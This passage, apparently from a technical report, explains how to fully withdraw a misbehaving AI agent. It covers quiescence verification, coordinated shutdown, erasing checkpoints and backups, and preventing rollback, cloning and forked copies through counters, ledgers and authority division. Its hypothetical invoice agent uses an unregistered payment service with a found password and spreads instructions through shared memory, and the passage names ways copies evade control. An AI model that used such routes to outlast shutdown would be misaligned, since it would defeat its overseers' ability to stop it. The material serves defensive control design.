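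The comparison shows that the fence, rather than the cancellation or the new epoch, blocked the late effect. But it doesn't show whether real banks and queues can supply the evidence, or how long a certificate would take.

The proof applies more widely than the tests, but only where its assumptions hold. The records must show which authority each task relies on, the fences must work, and the gateways must report accurately. Neither a crash nor a recovery may undo an epoch or a fence. The list of systems must also be complete, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Even if all these conditions hold, the certificate doesn't mean that anyone has reversed earlier payments.

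### Why the verifier needs three verdicts

The verifier can return "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". "Not quiescent" means it has found a specific problem, such as an open task, which the engineer can then close. "Indeterminate" means it has found no remaining work but lacks some of the evidence, perhaps because the bank is unreachable. The engineer then has to obtain the evidence or isolate the system concerned. If the verifier finds an open task while the bank is unreachable, it returns "not quiescent", because the open task is enough to show that work remains.

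The verifier needs a third verdict, "indeterminate", for a bank it can't reach. With only two, it would have to count the bank as stopped, which could be dangerously wrong, or as still active, which could send the engineer looking for work that doesn't exist. Waiting alone never changes "indeterminate" to "quiescent", so the operator can't promise a certificate within a fixed time *T* if a partition may last indefinitely. Fences already in place keep working during the partition.

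A verifier can't confirm that no work is left at a provider that offers no way to query its remaining work, no fence, no reliable expiry and no final receipt. The provider may have nothing left to do, or it may have a delayed task that will make a payment tomorrow, and the operator sees the same evidence in both cases. If the task exists, a verdict of "quiescent" is wrong. Better software can't solve this because only the provider has the missing information.

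The company can often avoid the problem by choosing the agent's providers carefully. For example, if a payment provider reliably cancels unused reservations after 24 hours and the agent can no longer make new ones, the company can wait a day and count the old ones as closed.

### Tasks that start when an agent falls silent

Stopping an agent can start new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. The scheduler behaved similarly when it restarted the invoice agent at 14:01 because the process was missing.

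Lu proposes coordinated shutdown, a procedure for environments where researchers test AI agents. While an agent runs, the environment records all the work it starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved. The agent can't change these records. When the run has to stop, a controller uses them to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Before stopping the agent, the controller must disable any task that would be triggered by the agent's silence.

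The controller also has to deal with saved instructions, shared memory and changed configurations, which can affect other agents after the run has ended. For the invoice agent, the controller might have to delete an instruction in shared memory for other agents to pay invoice 118.

Finding every task that depends on the agent's signal takes time, and a misbehaving agent could do damage meanwhile. A fence can reduce this risk because it blocks the agent's effects without ending its process. The company could immediately raise the epoch at the payment gateway, leave the process running while engineers disable the tasks that would start when its signal stops, and then kill it. Raising the epoch wouldn't block a task that used a different authority or bypassed the gateway. Leases can also cause problems, because a process that exits when its lease expires may stop signaling before anyone has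 disabled those tasks.

Coordinated shutdown is a design proposal without test results. It can stop only work that is recorded and still under the operator's control, so, like the quiescence certificate, it depends on a complete inventory.

### Finding systems that nobody registered

The verdict is "indeterminate" if a listed provider can't supply evidence, but a provider missing from the list doesn't affect the verdict. Suppose the invoice agent found a password for a second payment service and scheduled a payment there for Friday. If nobody registered that service, the verifier won't request its certificate and can return "quiescent" on Thursday, even though the payment will still go out.

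Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover routes to an effect that are missing from the list, so an operator has to check the list against records that the agent neither creates nor controls.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills from cloud companies, model providers and other services | Servers, model calls and paid accounts that nobody registered | Free services, accounts that someone else pays for, and recent use that is not yet on a bill |
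| Network flow records, which show which machines exchanged data and when | Connections to unlisted services | What the agent asked for inside an encrypted connection, and traffic from machines outside the company |
| Logs from services that issue or check credentials | New credentials, renewals and the services that accepted them | Passwords copied from files, and credentials that an outside company issued |

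The engineer could start with every system the agent could access, then add any others that appear in these records during the run. Each unfamiliar entry needs an explanation. If an entry is part of the agent's work, the company has to begin a new withdrawal with that system added to the list, because the protocol doesn't allow changes to a frozen list.

Comparing two records also gives a rough estimate of how many systems are missing from both. Suppose the bills list 40 outside systems and the credential logs list 30, with 24 in both. The combined list contains 46 systems. The bills include 24 of the 30 systems in the logs, or 80 per cent. If they include the same share of all systems, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50, so about four are missing from both records. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations.

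The estimate assumes that appearing in one record doesn't make a system more likely to appear in the other. That is doubtful here, because a free service that an agent reaches through an employee's browser may leave no trace in either record. More than four systems are therefore probably missing.

Even a record of the agent's activity may not identify the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the online identity standards body OpenID Foundation, warns that services often can't distinguish agents from the users they act for, so a log might show only that an accountant signed in. Agents that operate a web browser also bypass services' controls on requests from programs. Some services let any program register without proving who runs it, which creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The company can reduce these problems by giving each agent its own identity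 and credentials, and by preventing agents from using employees' accounts.

Long chains of delegation are harder to trace. If the invoice agent gives a task to a supplier's agent, the company's records may show that first connection but not the agents that the supplier's agent enlists. The company needs the supplier's records or a certificate that covers those agents.

Network, credential and billing records reveal running copies of an agent more readily than stored ones. A dormant backup of the agent's checkpoint may generate no traffic and use no credentials, and its cost may be too small to notice in the company's ordinary storage bill.

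## Deleting saved state from every store and backup

Someone who finds a forgotten backup of the invoice agent could restore it months later, so the company also has to delete the agent's checkpoints. This is difficult because storage systems keep extra copies to protect data from accidents, and the more copies there are, the harder it is to find and delete them all. Perlman (2005), in *The Ephemerizer*, notes that deleted data may remain on backup media or in swap space, the part of a disk that a computer uses as extra memory.

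### How deleted data comes back

Suppose the company keeps its checkpoints in Apache Cassandra, a database that stores replicas on several machines. Three machines have a copy of a checkpoint, and one of them is offline when the engineer deletes the checkpoint. If the other two simply removed their copies, Cassandra's repair process, which makes replicas match, would later copy the checkpoint back to them from the third machine.

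Cassandra therefore records each deletion with a time-stamped tombstone. According to Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones*, queries ignore any value older than the tombstone, and repair copies the tombstone to the machine that missed it. By default, Cassandra keeps tombstones for 864,000 seconds, or ten days, and then lets routine clean-up remove them. If a machine is offline for longer, the checkpoint can return:

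1. On 1 March, one of the three machines loses its connection.
2. On 2 March, the engineer deletes the checkpoint, and the other two machines store tombstones.
3. After 12 March, those two machines discard their tombstones.
4. On 15 March, the third machine reconnects with its old copy. No machine has a record of the deletion any more, so the next repair copies the checkpoint back to the other two.

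*How is data deleted?*, a guide from DataStax, which sells Cassandra-based products, recommends running a repair whenever a machine recovers and on every table once per grace period, which is how long Cassandra keeps tombstones. But if a machine has been away for longer than that, a repair would spread its old data to the others, so its operator should wipe it and rebuild it from them. Cassandra can also keep each tombstone until a repair has covered the data.

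Another option is to give each checkpoint an expiry time when the software first writes it. Every replica then stores the expiry time with the data, so an offline machine doesn't need to receive a deletion message. DataStax says a table needs no regular repair for this purpose if all its records expire this way and nobody deletes any by hand.

Even a tombstone that reaches every machine doesn't immediately erase the checkpoint. The old value can remain in the database's files until clean-up removes it, and someone who copies the disk before then may be able to recover it.

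### Copies outside the database

Retention periods vary widely between companies. The table shows plausible settings for the company that runs the invoice agent.

| Where a copy can remain | How long it stays |
|---|---|
| Caches | Minutes to days |
| Disk snapshots | 7 days |
| Nightly database backups | 35 days |
| Logs of model calls and tool results | 90 days |
| Monthly archives | 1 year |
| Sandbox snapshots in E2B | Until someone deletes them |
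| Summaries and memory files | Until an agent or a person deletes them |

With these settings, a checkpoint that the engineer deletes today could remain in a monthly archive for almost a year. In *A Revocable Backup System*, Boneh and Lipton (1996) write that organisations commonly made a full backup every month and kept the tape forever. To erase one file, an operator had to load every tape in turn and could easily miss one. Some companies now protect their backups from ransomware by making them impossible to change for a set period, so even an administrator can't delete a checkpoint early.

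Restoring a backup can undo a deletion. If an engineer deletes a checkpoint this morning, the database fails this afternoon, and the company restores last night's backup, the checkpoint will return. The company therefore needs to keep a list of deletions outside the database and reapply it after every restore.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

Boneh and Lipton found a way to erase a file from every backup tape without loading any of them. Their system encrypts the file before writing it to tape and later destroys the key, a technique now called cryptographic erasure. For the invoice agent, it could work as follows:

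1. A key service creates a new random key for each checkpoint.
2. The software encrypts the checkpoint before storing it anywhere, so every replica and backup contains only encrypted data.
3. The service stores all the keys in a small key file, separate from the checkpoints.
4. Whenever it backs up the key file, the service encrypts the backup under a new master key. It stores the master key elsewhere and destroys the previous one.
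5. To erase a checkpoint, the engineer deletes its key from the key file.
6. At the next backup, the service replaces the master key. Older backups of the key file still contain the deleted key, but nobody can read them any more.

The key file needs a backup because losing it would make every checkpoint unreadable, so the erasure becomes final only after step 6, which takes up to 24 hours if the service makes daily backups. The service must also remove the old master key from the key file before backing it up. Otherwise, someone with the current master key could open the latest backup, find the previous master key there and use it to open the backup before that, and so on through all the older backups.

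Boneh and Lipton's system can also erase old versions automatically. If a user sets it to create a new key every month and keep twelve old ones, backups more than about a year old become unreadable. An operator could use the same method to keep only an agent's last 20 checkpoints readable, no matter how many backups exist.

An agent that saves its state after every step would need many keys, but the system can calculate them from one another. Let *f* be a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and let each new key be

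*K*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*K*ᵢ).

The service stores only the oldest key it still needs and calculates the later ones. To erase the oldest checkpoint, it replaces *K*ᵢ with *f*(*K*ᵢ), and nobody can then calculate *K*ᵢ from the new key. However, anyone who has an old key can calculate all the later ones. This method therefore suits routine expiry better than an emergency in which a key may have leaked.

### When the US standard accepts key destruction

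In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its advice on erasing storage, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2). The new version still accepts cryptographic erasure and adds advice on destroying keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the storage device.

The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard sets several conditions:

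- The organisation must have encrypted all the data before storing it. If unencrypted data was ever on the device, or nobody knows whether it was, destroying the key is not enough.
- The organisation must destroy every copy of the key, or every copy of another key that encrypts it.
- If backups of the key exist, the organisation needs a high level of confidence about where they were and how it managed them.

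BitRaser, which sells erasure software, likewise warns in its summary of the final version that backed-up or externally stored keys may make the method unsuitable. The summary also says that encryption strength must be at least 128 bits and that organisations must document each erasure.

Agent operators may have few alternatives to cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that it may be the only workable option in cloud storage, because customers have no direct access to the disks. Overwriting is unreliable even on a company's own flash drives, because ordinary write commands can't reach the drives' spare areas. Destroying a key typically takes a fraction of a second, regardless of how much data it protects.

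The first condition matters most for agents. If the company turns on encryption only after the double payments begin, all earlier checkpoints will remain readable in its backups.

### Dividing the key among custodians

The company needs its master key to survive accidents, but each extra copy is another one to destroy. Secret sharing reduces this conflict. It divides a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. To make restoration impossible, the company must leave at most *k* − 1 shares in existence, so at least

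*n* − (*k* − 1) = *n* − *k* + 1

custodians have to destroy theirs.

| Shares needed to rebuild the key | Custodians who must destroy their shares | Shares the company can lose without losing the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |

With a 3-of-5 threshold, any three custodians can restore the agent, and any three can prevent restoration by destroying their shares. If the company orders all five to destroy their shares, the erasure therefore works even if two custodians are unreachable or secretly keep theirs.

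Suppose each custodian has a one per cent chance of failing to destroy a share, independently of the others. Restoration remains possible only if at least three fail, and the probability of that is about one in 100,000. If each of the five held a complete copy of the key instead, a single failure would be enough, and the probability would be about 4.9 per cent. The calculation does not hold if the custodians can fail together, for example because they all use the same backup software.

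Boneh and Lipton proposed dividing the master key among several independent online services. Each service would create a new public and private key pair every day and destroy the old private key. A company would encrypt each service's share of the master key with that service's public key for the day and store the result on the backup tape. But Perlman (2007), in *File System Design with Assured Delete*, points out that if keys are destroyed on a fixed schedule, a company whose systems are down for too long after a disaster could lose all its data.

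### How long erasure takes

Deleting a key from the key file doesn't remove it from programs that have already loaded it. Let *C* be the longest time a program may keep a key in memory, *B* the time until the next backup of the key file, and *D* the time it then takes enough custodians to destroy their shares of the old master key. If the key service stops issuing the agent's keys at time 0, nobody can use them to restore a checkpoint after

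max(*C*, *B* + *D*).

If programs may keep keys for five minutes, the next backup is 24 hours away, and the custodians need two hours, the erasure takes up to 26 hours. The company can shorten this by backing up the key file immediately. If that takes ten minutes, the total falls to 2 hours and 10 minutes. If recovering the key requires shares from 3 of 5 custodians, *D* ends when the third share is gone, so the two slowest custodians don't delay the erasure.

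A snapshot can remove the upper limit on *C*. E2B's snapshots include the memory of running processes, so they would also contain any key that a program in the sandbox had loaded and still held in memory. The operator should decrypt checkpoints in a separate service and never give the sandbox the key.

Many cloud key services wait days or weeks before destroying a key, in case the request was a mistake. The operator can usually disable the key immediately, which blocks new decryption, but an administrator can re-enable it until the waiting period ends.

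### Keys with an expiry date

Perlman designed the Ephemerizer to make data unreadable on a date chosen in advance. It is an outside service that publishes a list of public keys, each with an expiry date, and destroys the matching private key on that date. In the version that Perlman designed for file systems, it works as follows:

1. The file system creates one master key for each expiry date and uses it to encrypt all the files that expire on that date.
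2. It encrypts a copy of each master key with the Ephemerizer's public key for the same date and adds a further layer of encryption with a secret of its own.
3. It stores these encrypted copies in its backups and keeps the usable master keys only in memory.
4. After a restart or a disaster, it asks the Ephemerizer to decrypt the copies.
5. Once the date has passed, the Ephemerizer no longer has the private key, so nobody can recover the master key from any backup.

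The file system must also delete the expired master key from its own memory. If the Ephemerizer has one key per day, about 10,000 keys cover 30 years, and all customers can share them. The file system disguises each master key before sending it to the Ephemerizer for decryption, so the Ephemerizer never has the decrypted key.

An Ephemerizer can fail by losing a key too early or by keeping it too long. Perlman therefore recommends using several independent Ephemerizers with secret sharing. None of them needs to back up its keys, because the others can replace one that fails.

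A short expiry limits how long an overlooked checkpoint remains usable. If the invoice agent's checkpoints expire after two days, a colleague who finds one a week later can't load it. But an agent waiting a week for a manager's approval would also lose its saved state, unless the software saved it again with a later expiry date.

Perlman's design also lets the owner of a group of files protect them with a special key that the owner can suspend or destroy at any time. In one example, a spy ship's data becomes unreadable after capture because the Ephemerizer will not use the key for anyone on board. The company could use one such key for all the invoice agent's checkpoints, suspend it at 14:00, let investigators examine the checkpoints under supervision, and then destroy the key. This would preserve evidence of what went wrong without leaving the agent available to anyone who finds a backup.

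### Vanish and the limits of an open network

Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009) designed the system in *Vanish* to make data expire without a service that users had to trust. They noted that the Ephemerizer had not been widely adopted after several years and suggested that people might be reluctant to rely on it. Their system encrypts a message, divides the key into shares and scatters them across Vuze, a file-sharing network of more than a million computers, which delete stored values after about eight hours. Once too many shares are gone, nobody can rebuild the key.

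With a single share, about one per cent of keys disappeared too early, and about five per cent lasted well beyond eight hours. With 50 shares, of which any 45 could rebuild the key, both problems affected fewer than one key in a thousand. By the formula for custodians, such a key becomes unrecoverable when 50 − 45 + 1 = 6 shares are gone.

Geambasu and colleagues estimated that it would cost an attacker about $860,000 a year to join the network and save the shares before they expired. A year later, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010) that it would cost far less. They used a Sybil attack, joining the network under many false identities, and recorded the data that other computers copied to them. In one test, they collected 957 of 1,040 shares and decrypted all 104 messages. The table gives their estimates of the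 yearly cost.

| Messages recovered | Vanish's default setting, 7 of 10 shares | Recommended setting, 45 of 50 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | $1,950 | $4,850 |
| 90 per cent | $3,750 | $6,900 |
| 99 per cent | $5,900 | $9,000 |

The original estimate was for recovering 25 per cent of messages at the recommended setting, so $860,000 should be compared with $4,850, a factor of about 177. Geambasu and colleagues tested a private network of 8,000 running instances of the Vuze program, many of them sharing a machine, and extrapolated the results to a million. Wolchok and colleagues say that Geambasu's team also assumed every false identity had to stay connected all the time, and probably based the cost on the ordinary Vuze program, which uses a lot of memory.

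Secret sharing also helped the attacker more than Geambasu and colleagues expected. At the recommended setting, the attacker needs about 86 per cent of all shares to recover a quarter of the messages, but only about 93 per cent to recover nine-tenths of them. Requiring more shares would make the attack harder, but legitimate users would lose messages early. In the researchers' tests, keys that needed 99 of 100 shares lasted only about four hours.

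Vuze was built for file sharing, so it was designed to keep data available as computers joined and left. It stored each value on 20 computers and regularly made new copies, including on computers that had just joined. This gave an attacker many chances to record a key. Wolchok and colleagues concluded that Vuze's developers were unlikely to make the network less reliable for the benefit of Vanish. A private network would keep out false identities, but its users would have to trust whoever ran it, which Vanish was meant to avoid.

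A few named custodians are a better choice for the company than an open network. The company can set rules for them in a contract and inspect how they store their shares, but it can't tell whether a stranger's computer has recorded one. A custodian can still keep a secret copy, but the threshold limits the damage. Wolchok and colleagues warn that people may be less careful about deleting data if they think it will expire by itself, so the company should still delete old checkpoints even if it expects to destroy their keys.

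### What erasure cannot reach

Destroying a key doesn't affect data that someone has already decrypted. Perlman says that her system doesn't stop users from saving decrypted files, and Geambasu and colleagues assume that the people who may read a message won't keep a copy. Decrypted copies are harder to control with an agent because its software has to decrypt the saved state whenever the agent resumes. The software also sends the model readable text on every call, and the model provider may keep that text in its logs. Tools, debugging programs and the agent itself can save other parts of the state. The company has to delete all these copies separately.

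Encryption also doesn't prevent someone from putting back an old encrypted checkpoint while its key still exists.

Information that has spread to other agents' memories is even harder to remove. Suppose the invoice agent wrote in a shared memory that suppliers who send a second reminder should be paid immediately. A purchasing agent then included this in a summary, and a third agent turned the summary into a reusable procedure. Even if the company destroys every checkpoint of the invoice agent, the other agents may still follow the rule and cause duplicate payments.

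Deleting the original note may not erase it. Ding and colleagues describe deletion in current agent memories as changing only what a search retrieves. They argue that deletion should also extend to everything derived from the item, but nothing in a typical agent prevents a deleted record from surviving in a summary or another derived store.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers related to agents that learn from their own experience. It found much more work on controlling what enters an agent's memory and how the agent uses it than on repairing what the agent has derived from a bad entry. Proving that a repair worked is also harder than proving that a weakness exists, because one successful attack is enough to show a weakness, but a repair has to cover every place where the bad entry's influence could become active again.

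The company can prepare by recording the sources of each memory, summary and procedure. When it deletes the invoice agent's note, it can then find everything derived from that note. If a summary also has other sources, the company can rebuild it from those. These records won't cover text that an agent copied without noting its source. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to test after agents resume learning, because a rule that seems to be gone may return from a summary that nobody checked.

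## Preventing an old or duplicate copy from running

As long as the keys to the invoice agent's checkpoints exist, anyone who can write to the checkpoint store can replace the current checkpoint with an older one, which is called a rollback. Encryption hides a checkpoint's contents, and a digital signature shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. Neither detects a rollback, because the old checkpoint is authentic. Two machines can also load the same checkpoint and both continue from it, which is called a fork. The checkpoint is valid on each machine, and nothing in it shows that the other machine has a copy.

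A rollback can restore a permission that the company has withdrawn. Suppose the agent's saved state includes a list of what it may do, and at noon the list allows payments without a manager's approval. At 14:00 the company removes that permission from the list. At 15:00 the machine crashes, and a scheduler loads the noon checkpoint. The agent can now make payments without approval again.

An attacker can cause the same thing deliberately. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an account holding 300. Its owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, then restarts the program from its original state and can spend the 300 again.

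### Sealed state and counters

Researchers have studied rollback mainly in trusted execution environments. In these, the hardware isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and can prove to outsiders what code the program runs, which is called attestation. Intel's trusted execution environment is SGX, and its isolated programs are called enclaves. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it first encrypts, or "seals", its state with a key tied to that program and that processor. The operating system stores the sealed file and can later return an older one.

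The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only increase. The program includes the counter's value in each saved state. If the counter is at 12 and the operating system supplies a state marked 11, the program does not load it.

The program has to save the state and advance the counter, and the machine may crash between the two steps:

- If the counter advances first, a crash leaves it at 13 while the newest saved state is 12. The program will refuse every state it is offered from then on.
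- If the program saves first, a crash leaves state 13 with the counter at 12. To recover, the program could repeat its last step from state 12, but an attacker could then crash the machine on purpose and repeat the step with a different input. A program that locks after three wrong passwords would allow unlimited guesses.

Hardware counters are also slow, wear out and can be deleted. Matetic and colleagues found that advancing an SGX counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), a simulated counter with a 60-millisecond delay limited a service to about 12 operations a second. Matetic and colleagues also found that the SGX counter's memory failed after about 1.05 million writes, a number that an agent saving its state every ten seconds would reach in about four months. Reinstalling Intel's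 software or removing the motherboard's battery deleted all the counters.

A hardware counter also stays on the old machine when a scheduler restarts the program on another. The system in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) transfers the old counter's value and adds it to the new machine's counter, which starts at zero.

### Memoir, ROTE and Nimble

Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir* (2011), solved the crash problem by recording which requests led to the current state instead of how many. Their system stores a short summary in a security chip. If *r*ₙ is the latest request, the new summary is

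*H*ₙ = hash(*H*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ),

where the hash is a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly produce from different requests. Each request goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary software writes the request to disk, where the previous state is already stored.
2. The protected program updates the summary in the chip.
3. The program carries out the request and returns its answer with a new sealed state.

If the machine crashes after step 2, the software gives the program the previous state and the last request. The program computes the hash of the two combined and continues only if it matches the summary in the chip, so an attacker who substitutes another password guess fails. Repeating the original request reveals nothing new, because the program must be deterministic and so returns the same answer. To meet this requirement, an agent's software would have to treat the model's replies as part of the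 input, as log-based recovery does.

Memoir depends on one chip, and if that chip fails, the program cannot continue. The chip's memory may also last for only about 100,000 writes, which one write per second would use up in 28 hours. A second version of Memoir writes to this memory only twice each time the computer starts, but it needs a backup power supply to save the summary before the computer loses power.

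ROTE stores each counter on several machines. Let *f* be the number of machines an attacker may have compromised and *u* the number that may be unreachable at any time. The group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines. An update may miss *u* of them, and another *u* may be unreachable when the program later asks for its counter. At least *f* + 1 machines with the latest value can still answer, so at least one of them is honest. If *u* equals *f*, the formula gives 3*f* + 1, which Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, also states as the number ROTE needs to be both safe and live. According to Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can then defeat the protection only by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state.

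ROTE advances the counter before the program seals its new state. If a crash happens between the two steps, no saved state will match the counter, as in the first case above. This order prevents rollback, but the program could be lost.

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a shared service for cloud customers that keeps a ledger, a list of entries that can only grow, in ordinary storage. Small trusted programs called endorsers store the latest entry and have no command for going back to an earlier one. When a program requests the latest entry, it includes a random number, and a majority of endorsers must sign the answer together with that number, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.

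With Nimble, the program first writes state 13 to storage and then adds a fingerprint of that state to the ledger as entry 13. If it crashes in between, the restarted program finds state 13 in storage but the ledger still at entry 12, and adds entry 13. The ledger accepts only one entry 13, so a repeated request does no harm. An agent should hold any payment that depends on state 13 until the ledger has the entry. Otherwise, an attacker could let the agent pay, crash it and restart it from state 12.

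| | Memoir | ROTE | Nimble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | The protected program and the chip work correctly, and nobody tampers with the hardware | At most *f* machines are compromised and *u* unreachable | The isolated hardware works, and most endorsers keep running |
| Measured time | 76 ms per request, on top of encryption | 1 to 2 ms per update on a local network | Typically under 2.5 ms with fast storage in memory, or 30 to 40 ms per new entry with replicated cloud storage |
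| After a crash between the two steps | The program repeats the same request | No saved state matches the counter | The program completes the ledger entry |

Nimble's delays, like those of Khan's SoundGate, are minor for an agent. Interruptions to the service are a bigger problem. An endorser that crashes loses its memory and cannot return, so Nimble has to replace it. In a test with a million ledgers, replacing endorsers stopped the service for about seven seconds. If most endorsers crash before Nimble can replace them, no program can confirm its latest state, and customers have to agree on a saved record to restart from.

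Rollback protection can also make a stop permanent. When someone upgrades a program under Memoir, the old version enters a final state where it rejects all requests, and nobody can return it to an earlier state. The invoice agent's software could enter the same kind of final state when it receives a signed stop order. Once the order is the latest entry in the ledger, every checkpoint from before 14:00 is out of date.

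But operators sometimes need to restore an old state, for example after a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier systems prevented this kind of recovery because they treated every rollback as an attack. The paper's system, Rebound, allows a rollback if a policy authorises it.

### Why a counter does not stop a clone

A clone is a second instance that runs at the same time as the first. A counter cannot detect a clone that has the latest state. If the counter is at 12 and two instances load state 12, both pass the check.

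Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 programs designed for SGX and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by cloning. Of those 14, three used monotonic counters and were safe from rollback, and another seven saved no state to roll back. SGX prevents anyone from copying an enclave's running memory or opening its sealed files on another machine. But whoever controls the operating system can start the same program many times on one machine. All the instances can open the same sealed files, and Intel acknowledges that SGX cannot tell the instances apart.

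Cloning could also undermine the controls used to stop an agent. Suppose a payment gateway looks up withdrawn permissions in a database inside an enclave. An attacker who controls the machine running the enclave could start two instances of it, then send the company's withdrawal to one and the gateway's queries to the other, so the gateway would continue to accept the agent. The place where a fence stores its epoch therefore needs protection against cloning.

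Some programs can detect or block clones without outside help, but only on one machine. One program in the survey, Proof of Luck, reserves every hardware counter when it starts, which leaves none for a clone or any other program. *No Forking Way* (2023), an earlier paper by Briongos and colleagues, introduced CloneBuster, which fills part of the processor's fast memory and measures how long it takes to read the data back. A clone uses the same part and displaces the data, which slows the reads. CloneBuster detected clones with high accuracy, but it would not detect a copy of the invoice agent in another data centre.

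In general, two clones start with the same code and the same state, so any check based only on these gives both the same answer. A network address does not settle the matter either, because, as *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) notes, software can imitate network resources. Something outside the copies has to record which one may run. For the invoice agent, such an authority could work as follows:

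1. A new instance creates a private key and proves through attestation what code it runs.
2. The authority checks whether the agent already has a live instance. If it does, the authority refuses the new one or first fences off the old one.
3. The authority records the new key in storage protected against rollback.
4. It releases the agent's credentials and the key to its checkpoints only to that instance.

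Unlike a snapshot of an SGX enclave, a snapshot of an ordinary sandbox taken after step 4 would include the private key. The authority could number the requests it receives and, if two copies both send request 41, refuse the second. This would reveal the fork, but the clone's request might arrive first.

### Dividing authority among copies

Admitting only one instance doesn't suit a company that wants several copies working at once. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol for this case in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. It covers agents that can change their own code, produce successors and return to earlier versions. Each authorised version is a "generation" with its own number, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's. A central ledger records every generation's parent, permissions and remaining budget, and gateways check the ledger before they allow an agent's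 action to take effect.

Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and forks into two copies. If each copy inherits the full grant, they can spend 200 in total, even though neither exceeds the original limit. Under the protocol, the ledger divides the grant between them, for example into 60 and 40, so the copies can spend at most 100 together.

Copies can combine their permissions as well as duplicate them. If one copy is allowed to read confidential data and another is allowed to send messages outside the company, the two together can leak the data. The protocol therefore treats sending particular data to a particular destination as a single permission, which one copy must hold in full.

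The ledger handles changes to the population in four main ways:

- **Replacement.** A single transaction activates the new generation and fences off the old one. With two separate steps, a crash in between could leave both able to pay.
- **Fork.** The parent loses its authority at the moment its children receive theirs. Their budgets can add up to no more than the parent had left.
- **Ancestor revocation.** Each generation carries a record of all its ancestors. Once the company revokes one, gateways refuse every descendant that depends on it. A descendant that was offline needs no message, because the gateway refuses its next request.
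- **Rollback.** The old code returns as a new generation with a new number and needs fresh approval. Money already spent stays spent, and earlier approvals do not return.

If *c* is the amount already spent and *b*ᵢ the remaining budget of each active generation, the ledger maintains

*c* + Σ*b*ᵢ ≤ 100.

The table follows one possible history.

| Event | Spent so far | Remaining budgets |
|---|---|---|
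| The company authorises A. | 0 | A: 100 |
| A spends 25. | 25 | A: 75 |
| A forks into B and C. | 25 | B: 40, C: 35 |
| B spends 10. | 35 | B: 30, C: 35 |
| The company replaces B with A's old code, as D. | 35 | D: 30, C: 35 |
| The company revokes C. | 35 | D: 30 |

D has the same code as A, but it doesn't recover A's 100 units or any permission that B lacked. If the company had revoked A instead of C, both C and D would have lost their authority. To continue the work, the company would then have to issue a new grant from a source independent of the agent.

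Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It decided all of them correctly through two command interfaces. They also compared it with simplified versions of four other rules.

| Rule | Correct out of 32 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any session that is still live | 14 | Accepted all 18 violations |
| Refuse any agent whose code has changed | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate cases |
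| Check each successor separately against its parent's limits | 29 | Missed the copied budget and two cases of inherited authority |
| Revoke authority along chains of delegation | 23 | Missed nine violations, including overlapping generations and a rollback |
| The full protocol | 32 | None |

The researchers chose the cases and wrote the simplified rules, so the scores show which mistakes each rule permits but not how often they would occur in practice. In another test, an agent spent 90 of 100 units before it was replaced, and its successor could spend only the remaining 10. The researchers also interrupted a replacement at 16 points. The ledger recovered to the state before the change in 12 cases and to the state after it in 4, and never left both generations active.

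They then connected the ledger to two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents can produce modified versions of themselves. In both, the gateway accepted the new version and rejected the one it replaced. The change to the Darwin Gödel Machine was a single scripted edit, so this did not test an agent freely rewriting itself.

Zhu and Wang's safety proof relies on ten assumptions, including complete mediation, a complete family tree and approval of each successor by someone independent of the agent. The ledger must also never return to an earlier state, so it needs rollback protection of its own, such as Nimble's. The prototype does not verify signatures or check who is sending a command. The crash tests used a ledger stored in files on one machine.

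### What a copy can still do

A copy that the ledger rejects can keep running, but it cannot spend the company's budget, obtain new credentials from the authority or prove that it is the approved instance. However, loading a readable transcript into another model elsewhere involves no counter or ledger.

Sealing the checkpoint helps only if the hardware protection holds and no readable version has left the protected program. Angel and colleagues note that current trusted execution environments do not protect against an attacker with physical access to the machine. Preventing the computation itself would require controlling the model weights or the chips.

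## Model weights and computing hardware as points of control

A copy that the company's ledger rejects can keep running, but it needs a model to choose each step and a machine to run that model. Cutting off access to either can stop copies the company has never found. How well this works depends on where the model runs.

### Cutting off the model

Suppose the invoice agent uses a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers. The company can revoke the key the agent uses to call it, or ask the provider to close the account. Every copy that uses the key then gets an error at its next call, wherever it is running. The agent should have its own key, because revoking a shared one would also stop the company's other software that uses it.

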